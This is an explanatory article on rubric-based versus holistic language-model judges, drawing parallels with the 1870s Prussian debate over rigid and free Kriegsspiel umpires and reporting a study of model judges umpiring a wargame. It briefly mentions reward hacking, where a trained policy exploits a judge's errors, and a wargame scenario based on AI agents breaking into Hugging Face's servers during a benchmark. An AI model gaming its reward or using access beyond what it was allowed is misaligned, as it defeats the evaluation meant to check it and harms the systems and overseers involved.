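# Rubric-Based and Holistic Judgment in Language Model Evaluators, with Lessons from Rigid and Free Kriegsspiel

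## What is the difference between scoring by a rubric and judging an answer as a whole?

A language model can grade another model's answer in two broad ways. In rubric-bound judging, it decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a written list, called a rubric, and a fixed formula turns those decisions into a score. The rubric often gives each criterion a weight. In holistic judging, the model reads the answer and gives a single overall verdict, as a teacher might give an essay a B. Prussian officers argued over a similar choice in the 1870s, when some of them wanted the umpire of a wargame to drop the tables and dice and rule from experience.

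A model judge, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autorater", is a language model that grades answers. Developers need one when no program can check the work. A script can confirm that code passes its tests, but it cannot check whether advice to a patient leaves out something important. An older method counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. According to *Prosa*, a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), these counts separate bad systems from good ones but fail to rank the good ones.

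Model judges are used to compare systems and to train them. To compare systems, a developer gives them the same questions, a judge scores the answers, and the average scores produce a ranking. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a small open model. The model wrote 16 answers to each medical or scientific question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them using a rubric of 7 to 20 items specific to that question.

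A judge's errors do more harm when its scores are used to train a model than when they are used to rank systems. An error in a ranking puts some system a few places too high, but in training the policy drifts toward whatever the judge wrongly rewards. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

### Three choices that people run together

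"Rubric" and "holistic" usually describe at least three decisions at once, and each decision can be made independently of the others.

One difference is whether the judge gives a single verdict or many. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides rubrics that ask for many verdicts into two kinds. Some call for a grade on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy or style. Others break quality down into small yes-or-no propositions, so the judge decides only whether the answer does something, not how well. The usual argument for many verdicts is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an answer influences the verdict on every separate point.

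*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, limits the halo effect by sending each criterion to the judge in a separate request. This stops one verdict from influencing the next, but it can't remove the halo entirely because the judge still reads the full answer every time. Malaquias Junior and colleagues instead put the whole list into one request and collect a yes or no for each item, which saves paying for the same conversation a dozen times.

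Another choice is between pointwise judging, which scores an answer alone, and pairwise judging, which picks the better of two. Either can be done with or without a rubric. A judge can apply a list of criteria to both answers in a pair, or give a single answer 7 out of 10 with no list. A pointwise score doesn't depend on another answer, while a pairwise result is a win rate against a particular opponent.

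Pointwise scores are convenient but coarse. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on the size of benchmarks, estimates that the noise floor on a scale of 0 to 5 ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. It puts the median improvement that researchers report at 0.28 points, which is below that range. The paper attributes this limit to pointwise rubric scoring and not to model judges in general.

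The remaining decision is who does the aggregation, the step that combines verdicts into one score. Gunjal and colleagues tried two methods. In their "explicit" version, the judge rules on each criterion and a weighted sum produces the reward. In their "implicit" version, the judge receives all the criteria, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional", and picks one number from 1 to 10. Both versions use a rubric, often the same one, but the rubric determines the score only in the explicit version.

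### Common set-ups between the extremes

Four arrangements cover most of what developers do. They run here from the most bound to the freest.

| Set-up | What the judge sees | What the judge returns | What combines the considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary checklist | One answer and a list of criteria | Yes or no for each criterion | A formula |
| Rubric read whole | One answer and the criteria for that question | One score | The judge |
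| Holistic judging with guidance | One or two answers and general notes on what to consider | One score or one choice | The judge |
| Free pairwise choice | Two answers | The better one | The judge |

The largest step in this table is from the first row to the second. A judge that reads a rubric and then chooses a score is closer to free judging than the word "rubric" suggests, because the score doesn't have to follow from the criteria. The judge can give an "Essential" item half the weight it should have, or mark an answer down for a fault that isn't on the list, and nobody can reconstruct the score from the individual criteria afterwards.

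Researchers don't agree on what to call this method. Gunjal and colleagues count their implicit version among the "rubric-guided" methods. Malaquias Junior and colleagues use "holistic" for a very similar procedure from an earlier benchmark, WildBench, in which the judge reads a checklist for the task and returns one score from 1 to 10. "Rubric" results from different papers may therefore not be comparable. "Holistic" is the better label, because the judge still decides how much each consideration counts.

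Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measured how closely judges' overall scores follow their scores on separate factors. They fitted a regression to predict the overall score from the factor scores, which would explain nearly all the variation if the judge combined the factors in some regular way. The unexplained part tended to be much larger than the shift in scores caused by reformatting the answers. The four judges were all older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones. The gap is also not necessarily a flaw, because the overall score may reflect a real merit or fault that no factor covers.

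### The weighted sum, with an example

The usual formula for rubric-bound judging is a weighted share. Give criterion number j a weight wⱼ, and let cⱼ be 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. With k criteria,

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight puts every question on the same scale from 0 to 1, whether its rubric has five items or twenty.

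Suppose a user writes that their father has crushing chest pain and is sweating, and asks what is going on. An invented rubric for the reply might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names likely causes | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Gives follow-up advice | 3 | No | 0 |
| Mentions risk factors | 2 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | No | 0 |
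| Total | 15 | | 8 |

The reply tells the user to call an ambulance immediately and names myocardial infarction and aortic dissection as likely causes, using those medical terms. It contains nothing else and scores 8/15, or 0.53.

A holistic judge could give the same reply 8 out of 10, reasoning that the user needed one instruction, the reply put it first, and risk factors can wait until the father is in hospital. Another could give it 5 because a frightened relative won't know what an aortic dissection is. Either score is defensible. With the rubric, somebody decided in advance that follow-up advice is worth three fifths as much as the call for an ambulance, and that weighting applies in every conversation the rubric covers. A holistic judge decides the weighting case by case and may decide it differently tomorrow.

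The weights are somewhat questionable. In the explicit version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues assigned them by hand: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall that the answer avoids. They concede that such weights are hard to tune. A weighted sum also lets minor points make up for missing a major one. A reply that met every criterion except the call for emergency care would score 10/15, or 0.67, which is higher than the score of the reply above.

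Under an all-or-nothing rule, the chest-pain reply would score 0 instead of 0.53 from the same verdicts, because it missed three items. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares systems on five medical benchmarks, one of which, PhysicianBench, uses such a rule and counts a case as a success only if the system passes every checkpoint. Readers therefore learn little from being told that an evaluation used a rubric unless they also know how it combined the verdicts.

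### Reliability, validity and how to measure agreement

A judge may lack reliability, meaning that its scores change on a second run or differ from those of other judges. It may also lack validity, meaning that its scores do not track the quality they are supposed to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer with a stuck needle gives the same reading at every temperature.

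In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven model judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits that either changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same, or changed what the claim asserted, so the verdict should have changed. After they set the judges' thresholds so that all were about equally steady, the verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the wording edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits to the claim itself. A researcher who had checked only for steadiness would have thought the judges excellent. The test covers one narrow kind of judgment, and judges may detect coarser faults more often.

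Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar split in a study of 21 judges. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would favour each position 50% of the time. A judge that always chose the first answer would look perfectly consistent in a test that only repeated the same pair in the same order.

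Agreement itself needs care, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed share of agreement and pₑ as the share to expect by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For example, two judges might grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail, with each passing 80. They both pass 72 and both fail 12, so they agree on 84. If each had chosen its 80 passes at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16/0.32 = 0.50, which means the judges achieved half of the possible agreement above chance.

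The same thing happens with real judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues put the kappa of a judge with "85% agreement" at about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole drop, since 85% agreement between two evenly matched options would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

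Krippendorff's alpha and Kendall's tau are also common. Alpha measures how much any number of judges agree beyond what chance would produce, and it can handle ordered scales and missing ratings. Tau measures how similarly two judges rank the same items, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

When one of the two raters is a human expert, researchers tend to read agreement as evidence of validity, which is reasonable only to the extent that the expert's labels are themselves valid. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the example of essays by English learners, which the human raters may have graded by comparison with other learners' essays. A model judge that applies the criterion literally will then disagree with them, partly because they followed an unwritten convention.

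### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI has built a prominent benchmark of each kind. HealthBench, from 2025, scores answers by a rubric. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. Each conversation has its own physician-written criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the benchmark to grade Google's AI Overviews, with 41,180 criteria for 3,474 answers, a median of 12 per answer. About 30% of the criteria described something the answer should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded each criterion in a separate request.

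Faults that the judge finds in the answer subtract points from the score's numerator, but only positive points go into the denominator. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through the case of a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The answer earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It missed 10 points by not calling for help in its opening sentences and another 8 by not giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It also took a 10-point penalty for failing to direct the user to emergency help at all. Its score was therefore (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12.

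Researchers treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each answer's negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores and averages over conversations, so a dangerous answer can offset points earned by a good one in another conversation. Researchers also weight questions differently. HealthBench gives every conversation equal weight, while Malaquias Junior and colleagues pool all their verdicts, so a question with twenty criteria counts twice as much as one with ten.

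In this design, physicians make their judgments when they write the criteria and set the points, which leaves the model judge with small questions to answer. OpenAI also published 60,896 physician grades on 34 criteria shared by many conversations, so anyone can check a model judge's grades against them.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, applies the same method to 525 cases from clinicians' own chats. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reference score for physician-written answers is 0.437. A score below one half on such a rubric evidently doesn't indicate incompetence, and the scores are better read as comparisons than as marks out of 100.

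*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has experts judge the finished work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which average about seven hours' work each and call for products such as spreadsheets, slide decks, legal documents and design files. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, experts in the occupation received the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts wrote down their reasons, but no formula turned those reasons into a score. The main result is a win rate, which measures how often a model's work was as good as or better than a human professional's.

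The argument for judging the answer as a whole is that experts also care about structure, style and relevance, which are hard to list in advance for a slide deck nobody has seen yet. But this takes hours, and experts can be influenced by things that shouldn't affect their choice. The researchers removed the models' names from the files, but they note that an expert could still have guessed the source, since OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned itself by name.

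Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model judge to make the same pairwise choices. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Both figures count it as half an agreement when only one side calls a tie, and neither corrects for chance. The researchers considered kappa and alpha, which do, less suitable because the scores are ordered, although alpha has a version for ordered scores. The 71% is still the better yardstick for the judge, since a judge is unlikely to match experts more closely than they match each other.

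Others have since used off-the-shelf models to make the whole comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge on GDPval tasks and compared some of its decisions with those of human experts. The model and the experts agreed on 23 of 32 decisions, a sample too small to tell whether the model does better or worse than OpenAI's own grader.

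## Why did Prussian officers disagree about rigid and free umpires?

In 1824 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), in which an umpire settled each fight by throwing dice and looking up the result in a table. Officers were still playing versions of it in the 1870s, when some began to argue in print about how much the umpire should decide. Some officers who had recently fought in real battles found the results hard to believe and the arithmetic tiresome. Jakob Meckel proposed keeping the dice and tables but letting the umpire set the odds. Julius von Verdy du Vernois dropped the dice and tables, so that the umpire decided every fight from experience.

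### How the game worked in 1824

Georg Leopold von Reisswitz designed an early version of Kriegsspiel, played on a large board of movable terrain squares, and King Frederick William III sponsored its introduction into the army in 1812. Reisswitz's son, a lieutenant in the Guard Artillery, replaced the board with a topographical map in 1824 and added dice.

*A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes two teams of officers sitting in separate rooms. The umpire, usually a senior officer, outlined the situation to both teams and told each its troop positions and objective. The teams handed in written orders every turn. Each move represented two minutes of real time, according to *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a textbook for the US Naval War College. The umpire put troops on the map only if the enemy could see them, and messages took time to arrive, as they would in the field.

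When two units fought, the umpire threw dice and found the result in a table of losses. The table accounted for the type and number of troops, the range and the terrain. The umpire showed the losses by swapping the unit's piece for one of lower value. After the game, the officers discussed each side's decisions.

The umpire could also refuse an order. According to Schuurman's *Models of war 1770–1830* (2017), the younger Reisswitz expected players to know enough about war to avoid silly moves. He thought more rules against such moves would distract from the main issues, so he left it to the umpire to forbid them, which kept much of the complexity out of the rulebook.

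Historians disagree about how much the 1824 rules left open. Vego (2012), in *German War Gaming*, says they covered virtually every contingency for forces up to divisions and corps. Schuurman calls them remarkably short and sketchy for such a sophisticated game. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected the surviving rulesets and lists the 1824 text at 71 pages, longer than any other until 1877, so it was short only compared with what such a game might have needed. Either way, the game that later officers called rigid gave its umpire some discretion from the start.

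The chief of the general staff recommended the game to the whole army, but its early success was uneven. The commander of the Twenty-Fourth Infantry Regiment prized the set almost as highly as the regimental flag, until one game ended in a drunken brawl and the regiment gave up playing. Interest grew with the wars of 1864 to 1871. Schuurman's tabulation of a 1908 bibliography shows no German publications on wargames in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s. Much of the new writing criticized the old game.

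### Meckel's complaints

Meckel, a first lieutenant who had fought in France, set out the most systematic criticism in *Studien über das Kriegsspiel* (Studies on the Wargame) in 1873. He objected that the rules tied the umpire to a mechanical pattern. An experienced officer running a game was supposed to teach younger officers how battles go, but he had to announce whatever result the table gave, even when it looked wrong. This made the job unattractive to the officers best able to do it.

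He also thought the game was too slow. Working out losses in detail took a long time and, in his view, added little realism. Finally, he complained that uninterested or incapable officers often ran the games. The rules already encouraged mechanical play, and these officers made it more mechanical.

The complaint about dull umpires is hard to reconcile with the complaint about rules, because if many umpires were incapable, giving them more power would give them more chances to rule badly. Meckel was thinking mainly of what a good umpire could do. He wrote that older textbooks had treated war as a theoretical science, but his own generation saw it as a practical art. In his view, the umpire should therefore be an artist too, an officer with "the gift of independent action and phantasy".

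### Three platoons against two

Meckel's main example was a small infantry attack. Three red platoons attack two blue ones. Blue holds a good defensive position, and red has to cross an open field. Suppose red loses a third of its men to blue's fire on the way. It arrives with the equivalent of two platoons, equal in number to blue. Under the traditional rules, red then has a good chance of winning.

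Meckel considered this completely unrealistic. Red's morale would suffer long before it had lost a third of its men, and blue would still be behind its defences. A young officer who learned from such results would be shocked by his first battle.

The traditional procedure settled the whole attack with a single calculation, so the umpire could not take account of what happened along the way. Meckel therefore split the attack into rounds. After each round, the umpire considered the physical and mental state of the troops and chose which column of the table to use for the next throw. As red's losses mounted, the umpire could lower its odds from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest".

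As an invented example, suppose the three columns give red a 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 chance of success, and red must succeed in three rounds in a row to take the position. Its chance of doing so is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 3%, compared with 50% for a single throw at even odds. Three throws at even odds would already cut the chance to 1/8, so only part of the drop comes from the umpire's judgment. An umpire who used this method carelessly would make long attacks very likely to fail just by asking for more throws.

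Meckel published a full game in 1875, with tables based on statistics from the recent wars. Schuurman reproduces the entry for an infantry platoon that fires for two and a half minutes at cavalry 400 to 500 metres away. These are the extremes of its five columns.

| Column chosen by the umpire | Hits on a roll of 1 | Hits on a roll of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest effect | 5 | 20 |
| Greatest effect | 60 | 120 |

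The best throw in the lowest column gives 20 hits, a third of what the worst throw gives in the highest, so the choice of column could matter far more than the dice. Meckel told the umpire to consider whether the firing platoon had a good position, whether it had just run there, whether it was under fire itself, and whether the enemy had surprised it. He gave no formula for choosing the column from these factors. The umpire could not award 200 hits, however favorable the circumstances, but had a great deal of power within the table's limits.

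Meckel's method dealt with realism but probably not with speed. Schuurman doubts that it made play faster, because an attack that once took a single calculation now took several, each with a fresh judgment. He infers this from the procedure and reports no timings, but the inference seems sound. In 1877 a Captain Naumann tried to make rule-bound play easier to run. According to McHugh, Naumann's umpire started with a standard loss figure based on experience and multiplied it to allow for the circumstances.

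### Verdy's game without dice

Verdy had headed the intelligence section of the Great General Staff, the army's central planning body, during the war with France. In 1876 he published *Beitrag zum Kriegsspiel* (Contribution to the Wargame), which did away with dice, loss tables and detailed rules. The title page of the French translation, Verdy du Vernois's *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre* (1877), advertised operations "without the aid of tables or dice". Schuurman found an earlier game of this kind, published anonymously in Zürich and dated 1840, but Verdy's became the model that others followed.

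Verdy took the idea from staff rides, in which officers travelled over real country and commanded imaginary troops. They wrote their orders and gave them to an umpire, who decided what happened without consulting a table. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, led such rides every year and, as Vego notes, settled outcomes by his own experience and judgment. Verdy reasoned that if this worked on real ground, it would work indoors on a staff map.

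The rest of the game resembled Reisswitz's. It still had two teams, written orders and an umpire who knew what both sides were doing, although matchsticks could replace the special pieces. The teams moved freely until the umpire decided that they had come within sight of each other, then took turns. The umpire estimated the result of each fight from its circumstances.

McHugh reports that even in this game the umpire had figures for the space troops occupied and the speed at which they marched. Fresh infantry on a good road covered 80 yards a minute, for example, and trotting cavalry 235. The umpire could lower these figures for tired troops or bad roads. In Meckel's example, a free umpire could calculate from the march rate that red needed five minutes to cross 400 yards of open field, but he would have to judge how many men red lost in that time and whether the rest kept going.

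A player in the older game could check a ruling against the table. In Verdy's game, an umpire on a staff ride had to justify his decisions afterward, when the officers reviewed the exercise. This protected players less in one respect, because a bad ruling had already affected the rest of the game. But it was probably better for teaching, because an umpire who had to defend his ruling could explain which mistake had made an attack fail, while a table could show only that it had failed.

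Verdy taught his method by example. Most of his book follows one imaginary game near Leipzig, in which a small eastern force has to protect its division's flank while a western force supports an attack on the city. He describes every order and every umpire's decision, then comments on what the commanders should have done differently. A reader could learn how an experienced umpire thought, but the book gave no procedure for reaching the same rulings.

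Verdy's method suited the way the army had begun to command troops. Under what Germans later called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, a commander told a subordinate what to achieve and let him choose how. After French rifle fire cut down closely packed German columns in 1870, the infantry had to spread out, which left more decisions to local officers. Verdy argued that a good commander had to judge how much each rule mattered in the circumstances, so it made sense to train such commanders under an umpire who could do the same.

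### Who could run a free game?

Meckel and Naumann were among those who cautioned that a free game needed a very good umpire. A mediocre officer could still produce a tolerable result by using the tables in a rigid game, but a free game gave him nothing to fall back on. According to Schuurman, the conclusion was that free games might suit the Great General Staff, while officers in ordinary regiments might do better with rigid ones.

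The Spectator made the same point in 1884 in *Kriegsspiel*, its review of the English translation of Verdy's book. The reviewer wrote that a good umpire was probably as rare as a good commander, and that the game's value depended almost entirely on the umpire's ability. The reviewer also blamed the shortage of umpires for the game's limited popularity in England. Verdy admitted that German officers often gave up attempts to play because nobody present knew how to run a game.

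Vego says that Verdy blamed much of the resistance to wargames on the difficulty beginners had with tables and loss calculations, an admission that could support either side. Supporters of free umpiring could argue that removing the tables would let more officers act as umpires. Opponents replied that more officers would then umpire badly, because free umpires had to know how battles went, and an army takes much longer to give officers experience of battle than to teach them the procedure a rule-bound umpire followed.

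Meckel seems to have regarded detailed rules as partly a temporary aid. In 1875 he expected them to become less necessary as more officers learned to lead a game, although the game he published that year was full of tables. Rules and judgment may also have suited different settings. In McHugh's account of later practice, larger German games moved towards free or partly free umpiring, while rigid methods partly survived in games with companies and battalions. These smaller games also gave officers information that helped them judge the large ones, so playing by rules may have trained some of the judgment that free umpiring required.

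Besides talent, General Staff officers had the advantage of a shared education, which partly explains why they could umpire without a shared rulebook. Mission tactics could break up an army if every officer had a different idea of what to do, and after 1870 senior commanders worried about subordinates who had acted on their own. The army therefore trained officers to think alike, through wargames, staff rides, lectures and military history. Two umpires who had been through this training under Moltke were more likely to give similar rulings than two officers from distant regiments.

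*Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, a modern account from the Naval Postgraduate School, says that free games declined as that experience disappeared. It says that players rarely challenged umpires who had fought in the 1860s and 1870s, but that the next generation of umpires lacked their authority. It adds that an umpire might give way to a player of higher rank. The account cites no sources, so it is weak evidence about how often this happened, but it is easy to believe that umpires in an army deferred to rank.

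### Did free umpiring replace the dice?

Schuurman writes that Verdy's game was a huge success and that most later German wargames were free. Henning considers this a common assumption that the surviving rulebooks do not support. Of the 18 rulesets in her collection, dating from 1824 to 1903, 16 use dice. Of the other two, one has no dice and the other, by Friedrich Immanuel, lets the umpire decide whether to throw them, though Immanuel calls them unnecessary.

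Henning's total looks less decisive when the rulesets are split at 1876, the year of Verdy's book.

| Published | Rulesets | Use dice | Leave it to the umpire | No dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1824–1875 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 1877–1903 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 18 rulesets appeared too early for Verdy's book to have influenced them, and several of those are new editions of the same work. Most of the five later ones still use dice, but the sample is tiny. Verdy's own book is not in the collection. The ruleset without dice is a 1903 version of Meckel's game by Meckel and Fritz von Eynatten, although Meckel's 1875 text stressed the importance of dice several times.

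Rulebooks are also a poor guide to how often people played without rules. Groups that used dice needed published tables, but a group with a trusted umpire needed only a map, so its games would leave little trace in a collection of rulesets. Schuurman's claim is about the games officers played, while Henning's evidence is about the books they could buy, so both may be right. Her study does rule out the idea that dice disappeared once Verdy published his book.

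Remarks from the time suggest that practice had moved away from the printed rules well before 1876. Thilo von Trotha, who had written a rule-bound wargame, remarked in a review of Verdy's book that the new method was essentially what players of the older game already did. Verdy said that his own wargame club had made similar changes nearly 20 years earlier. Meckel wrote that players had begun "emancipating themselves from the rules", and in a passage that McHugh quotes, he doubted whether anyone in the German army followed them strictly. Senior officers who disliked the old systems had stopped following them.

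These men had reasons to play down the novelty of free umpiring, since a conservative army would accept an old custom more readily than a reform. But Trotha had his own rules to defend and gained nothing by admitting that players ignored them. The dispute of the 1870s was probably less about whether umpires should depart from the rules than about whether to acknowledge this practice in the rulebooks.

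Later writers also disagree about how to classify Meckel. Vego counts him among the most influential supporters of the free wargame. Schuurman classes his game as rigid because it kept dice and tables, and McHugh places him on a middle course. Each description fits part of Meckel's method, in which the umpire freely chose a column of the table and then had to accept the dice result.

### Did players exploit the rules to win?

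A rule-bound game can tempt players to study the rules instead of war. The Naval Postgraduate School says that play in Prussia became more competitive and that many players began to use and abuse the rules to win, but it names no player, game or document. The officers whom Schuurman, McHugh and Vego quote complain that the game was slow, unrealistic and dull, but none of them accuses players of exploiting it. Trotha and Meckel did describe players bending the rules, but to get a better exercise rather than to win.

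The younger Reisswitz foresaw part of the problem. He gave the umpire power to forbid silly moves that the rules allowed. He also held that a player who carried out a sound plan in the simplest way had won the match, even with heavier losses than the opponent. Later designers kept insisting that officers should play to learn rather than to win, which may mean that some cared too much about winning.

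Players also had some motive to game the rules. Schuurman mentions that Moltke's club in Magdeburg ranked first in 1844, which suggests that clubs compared their skill. Schuurman also mentions that in later decades a poor performance in a wargame could ruin an officer's career. The closest complaint from the period is about a different game, Georg Venturini's wargame of 1797, which an American military journal of 1883, quoted by McHugh, dismissed as "a series of tricks". Venturini's players moved pieces across a grid of 3,600 squares under elaborate rules, so his game lent itself to tricks more than Reisswitz's map did. The claim that Kriegsspiel players gamed the rules is plausible, but for now it rests on a modern account.

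### Rigid, semi-rigid and free

Germans came to use *strenges Kriegsspiel*, or rigid wargame, for games with dice and tables, and *freies Kriegsspiel*, or free wargame, for games like Verdy's. Hobbyists still separate them. The handbook of Wargame Developments (2019) has one entry for Kriegsspiel and another for Free Kriegsspiel. McHugh's textbook defines both types, as well as games that fall between them.

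| Method | How the umpire reaches a result |
|---|---|
| Rigid | Applies models, data and tables, often with dice or another chance device |
| Semi-rigid | Uses rules for some situations and judgment for others, or applies rules that the director may override |
| Free | Relies on experience, judgment and objectivity |

McHugh illustrates the difference with a submarine commander who manoeuvres skilfully into position and fires a torpedo at a destroyer. According to the data, the torpedo has an 80% chance of hitting. A free umpire, perhaps a former submariner, admires the approach and rules a hit. A rigid umpire uses a chance device and accepts the result. In a semi-rigid game, the director may see the torpedo miss and award a hit anyway, because the commander deserved it or because sinking the destroyer would make a better game.

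The case for rules here is consistency, which researchers can now test directly on model judges. A rigid umpire gives every commander the same 80% odds, though individual results still vary with the dice. A free umpire's odds may depend on who is playing and which service the umpire belongs to. McHugh cites the Japanese navy's wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942 as a warning. Its umpires replaced some rule-bound results, always in Japan's favour, and the planners came away too optimistic. Rules that an umpire may override protect against bias only if someone monitors the overrides.

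Free umpires were faster than rigid ones for as long as people did the calculations by hand. In naval games before the Second World War, three minutes of game time often took more than thirty minutes to evaluate. Farrand Sayre, an American officer who urged his country to adopt the free game, said that rigid play had tried the Germans' patience and that "we have less patience than the Germans". But by the 1960s the Naval War College had an electronic simulator that worked out damage about a second after a player fired. The delay had come from the arithmetic, so a machine could remove it without giving the umpire more discretion.

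Meckel and Verdy mainly argued that umpires should use their expertise. An umpire who knows submarines can give a commander credit for a good approach, which a fixed 80% does not reflect. The best-known success of free games came in 1914. Before the war, the German and Russian general staffs had each used them to test a campaign like the one that followed in East Prussia, and Schuurman reports that they reached similar conclusions. Only the Germans acted on theirs, and historians have partly credited their victory at Tannenberg to this. This is some evidence that good umpires could foresee a real campaign, but people remember the games that proved accurate, and nobody seems to have counted how many were wrong.

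Players can exploit both rigid and free umpiring. A commander who has studied the tables can look for a shot that is rated too highly, and one who knows that the umpire is an old submariner can make the kind of attack that old submariners admire.

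## Do fixed rules make a model judge more consistent?

A model judge that adjusts a rulebook repeats its own rulings more often than one that decides freely. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured the difference by having language models umpire a wargame. A second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the judge started from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it ruled freely. Judges with the same rubric can still differ widely in how harshly they mark, and changing the rubric's layout can change a verdict.

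### A wargame replayed with the same dice

Epstein used an exercise about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, act over six turns that each represent a month. Epstein used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence and three sets of dice rolls. Each game has 42 actions, for a total of 378. The players follow a script and never react to a ruling.

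For each action, the player states a chance of success and lists arguments for and against. The umpire sets a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. The rulebook calculates both numbers:

difficulty = (100 − stated chance in per cent) / 5, rounded, + 1

modifier = arguments for − arguments against, kept between −3 and +3

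It also adjusts the modifier for the player's resources. A stated chance of 60% gives a difficulty of 9, since 12 of the die's 20 faces are 9 or higher.

In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the difficulty was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the difficulty at 12 and added no bonus, so the action failed on the same roll. Epstein counted such changes in outcome under four methods.

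| Method | Who sets the odds |
|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook |
| Semi-rigid | A model judge, which starts from the rulebook's numbers and explains any adjustment |
| Free | A model judge, which treats the player's stated chance as one more claim |
| Panel | Four model judges, which rule freely and separately; the median decides |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 each served as the single judge. The panel added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6.

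### How often did the judges contradict themselves?

Epstein ran both single judges again on the same actions and rolls. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed.

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 13.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% | 7.4 points |

Opus was less consistent under free ruling than under rigid rules in all nine games. Gemini was less consistent in six and equally consistent in three. The rigid method doesn't need a second run, because a formula always gives the same answer.

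Raising the roll an action needs by one point on a 20-sided die changes the outcome 5% of the time. Opus's 15.9% therefore corresponds to an average shift of about three points between runs when it ruled freely, and its 2.9% to about half a point when it adjusted the rulebook.

Starting from a rulebook's difficulty seems to make a judge more consistent even when the judge changes it, perhaps because the judge makes similar changes each time. Opus kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16.4% of its rulings, yet it was more consistent than Gemini, which kept it in 92.9%. Copying alone therefore probably doesn't explain the semi-rigid judges' consistency.

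The second runs took place six weeks after the first, and the providers could have updated the models in between. That may explain some of the differences between the runs. But an update would have affected both methods, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

### Changing the judge, or adding three more

Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid ruling and 17.5% under free ruling. Much of this is noise, because re-running the same judge also changes some outcomes. Epstein therefore subtracted the average of the two judges' own re-run rates, which was 4.4% for semi-rigid and 14.7% for free. That leaves about 3 percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to rule out a true difference of zero.

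Opus was probably the more lenient judge under free ruling, so the two models may not be interchangeable. Opus passed 287 actions and Gemini passed 251. They disagreed on 66, of which Opus passed 51 and Gemini passed 15. Noise alone would have produced a more even split. A count of changed outcomes doesn't show this difference in leniency.

With the panel, by contrast, the total hid most of the changes. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but because it turned 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, the number of passes rose only from 271 to 279.

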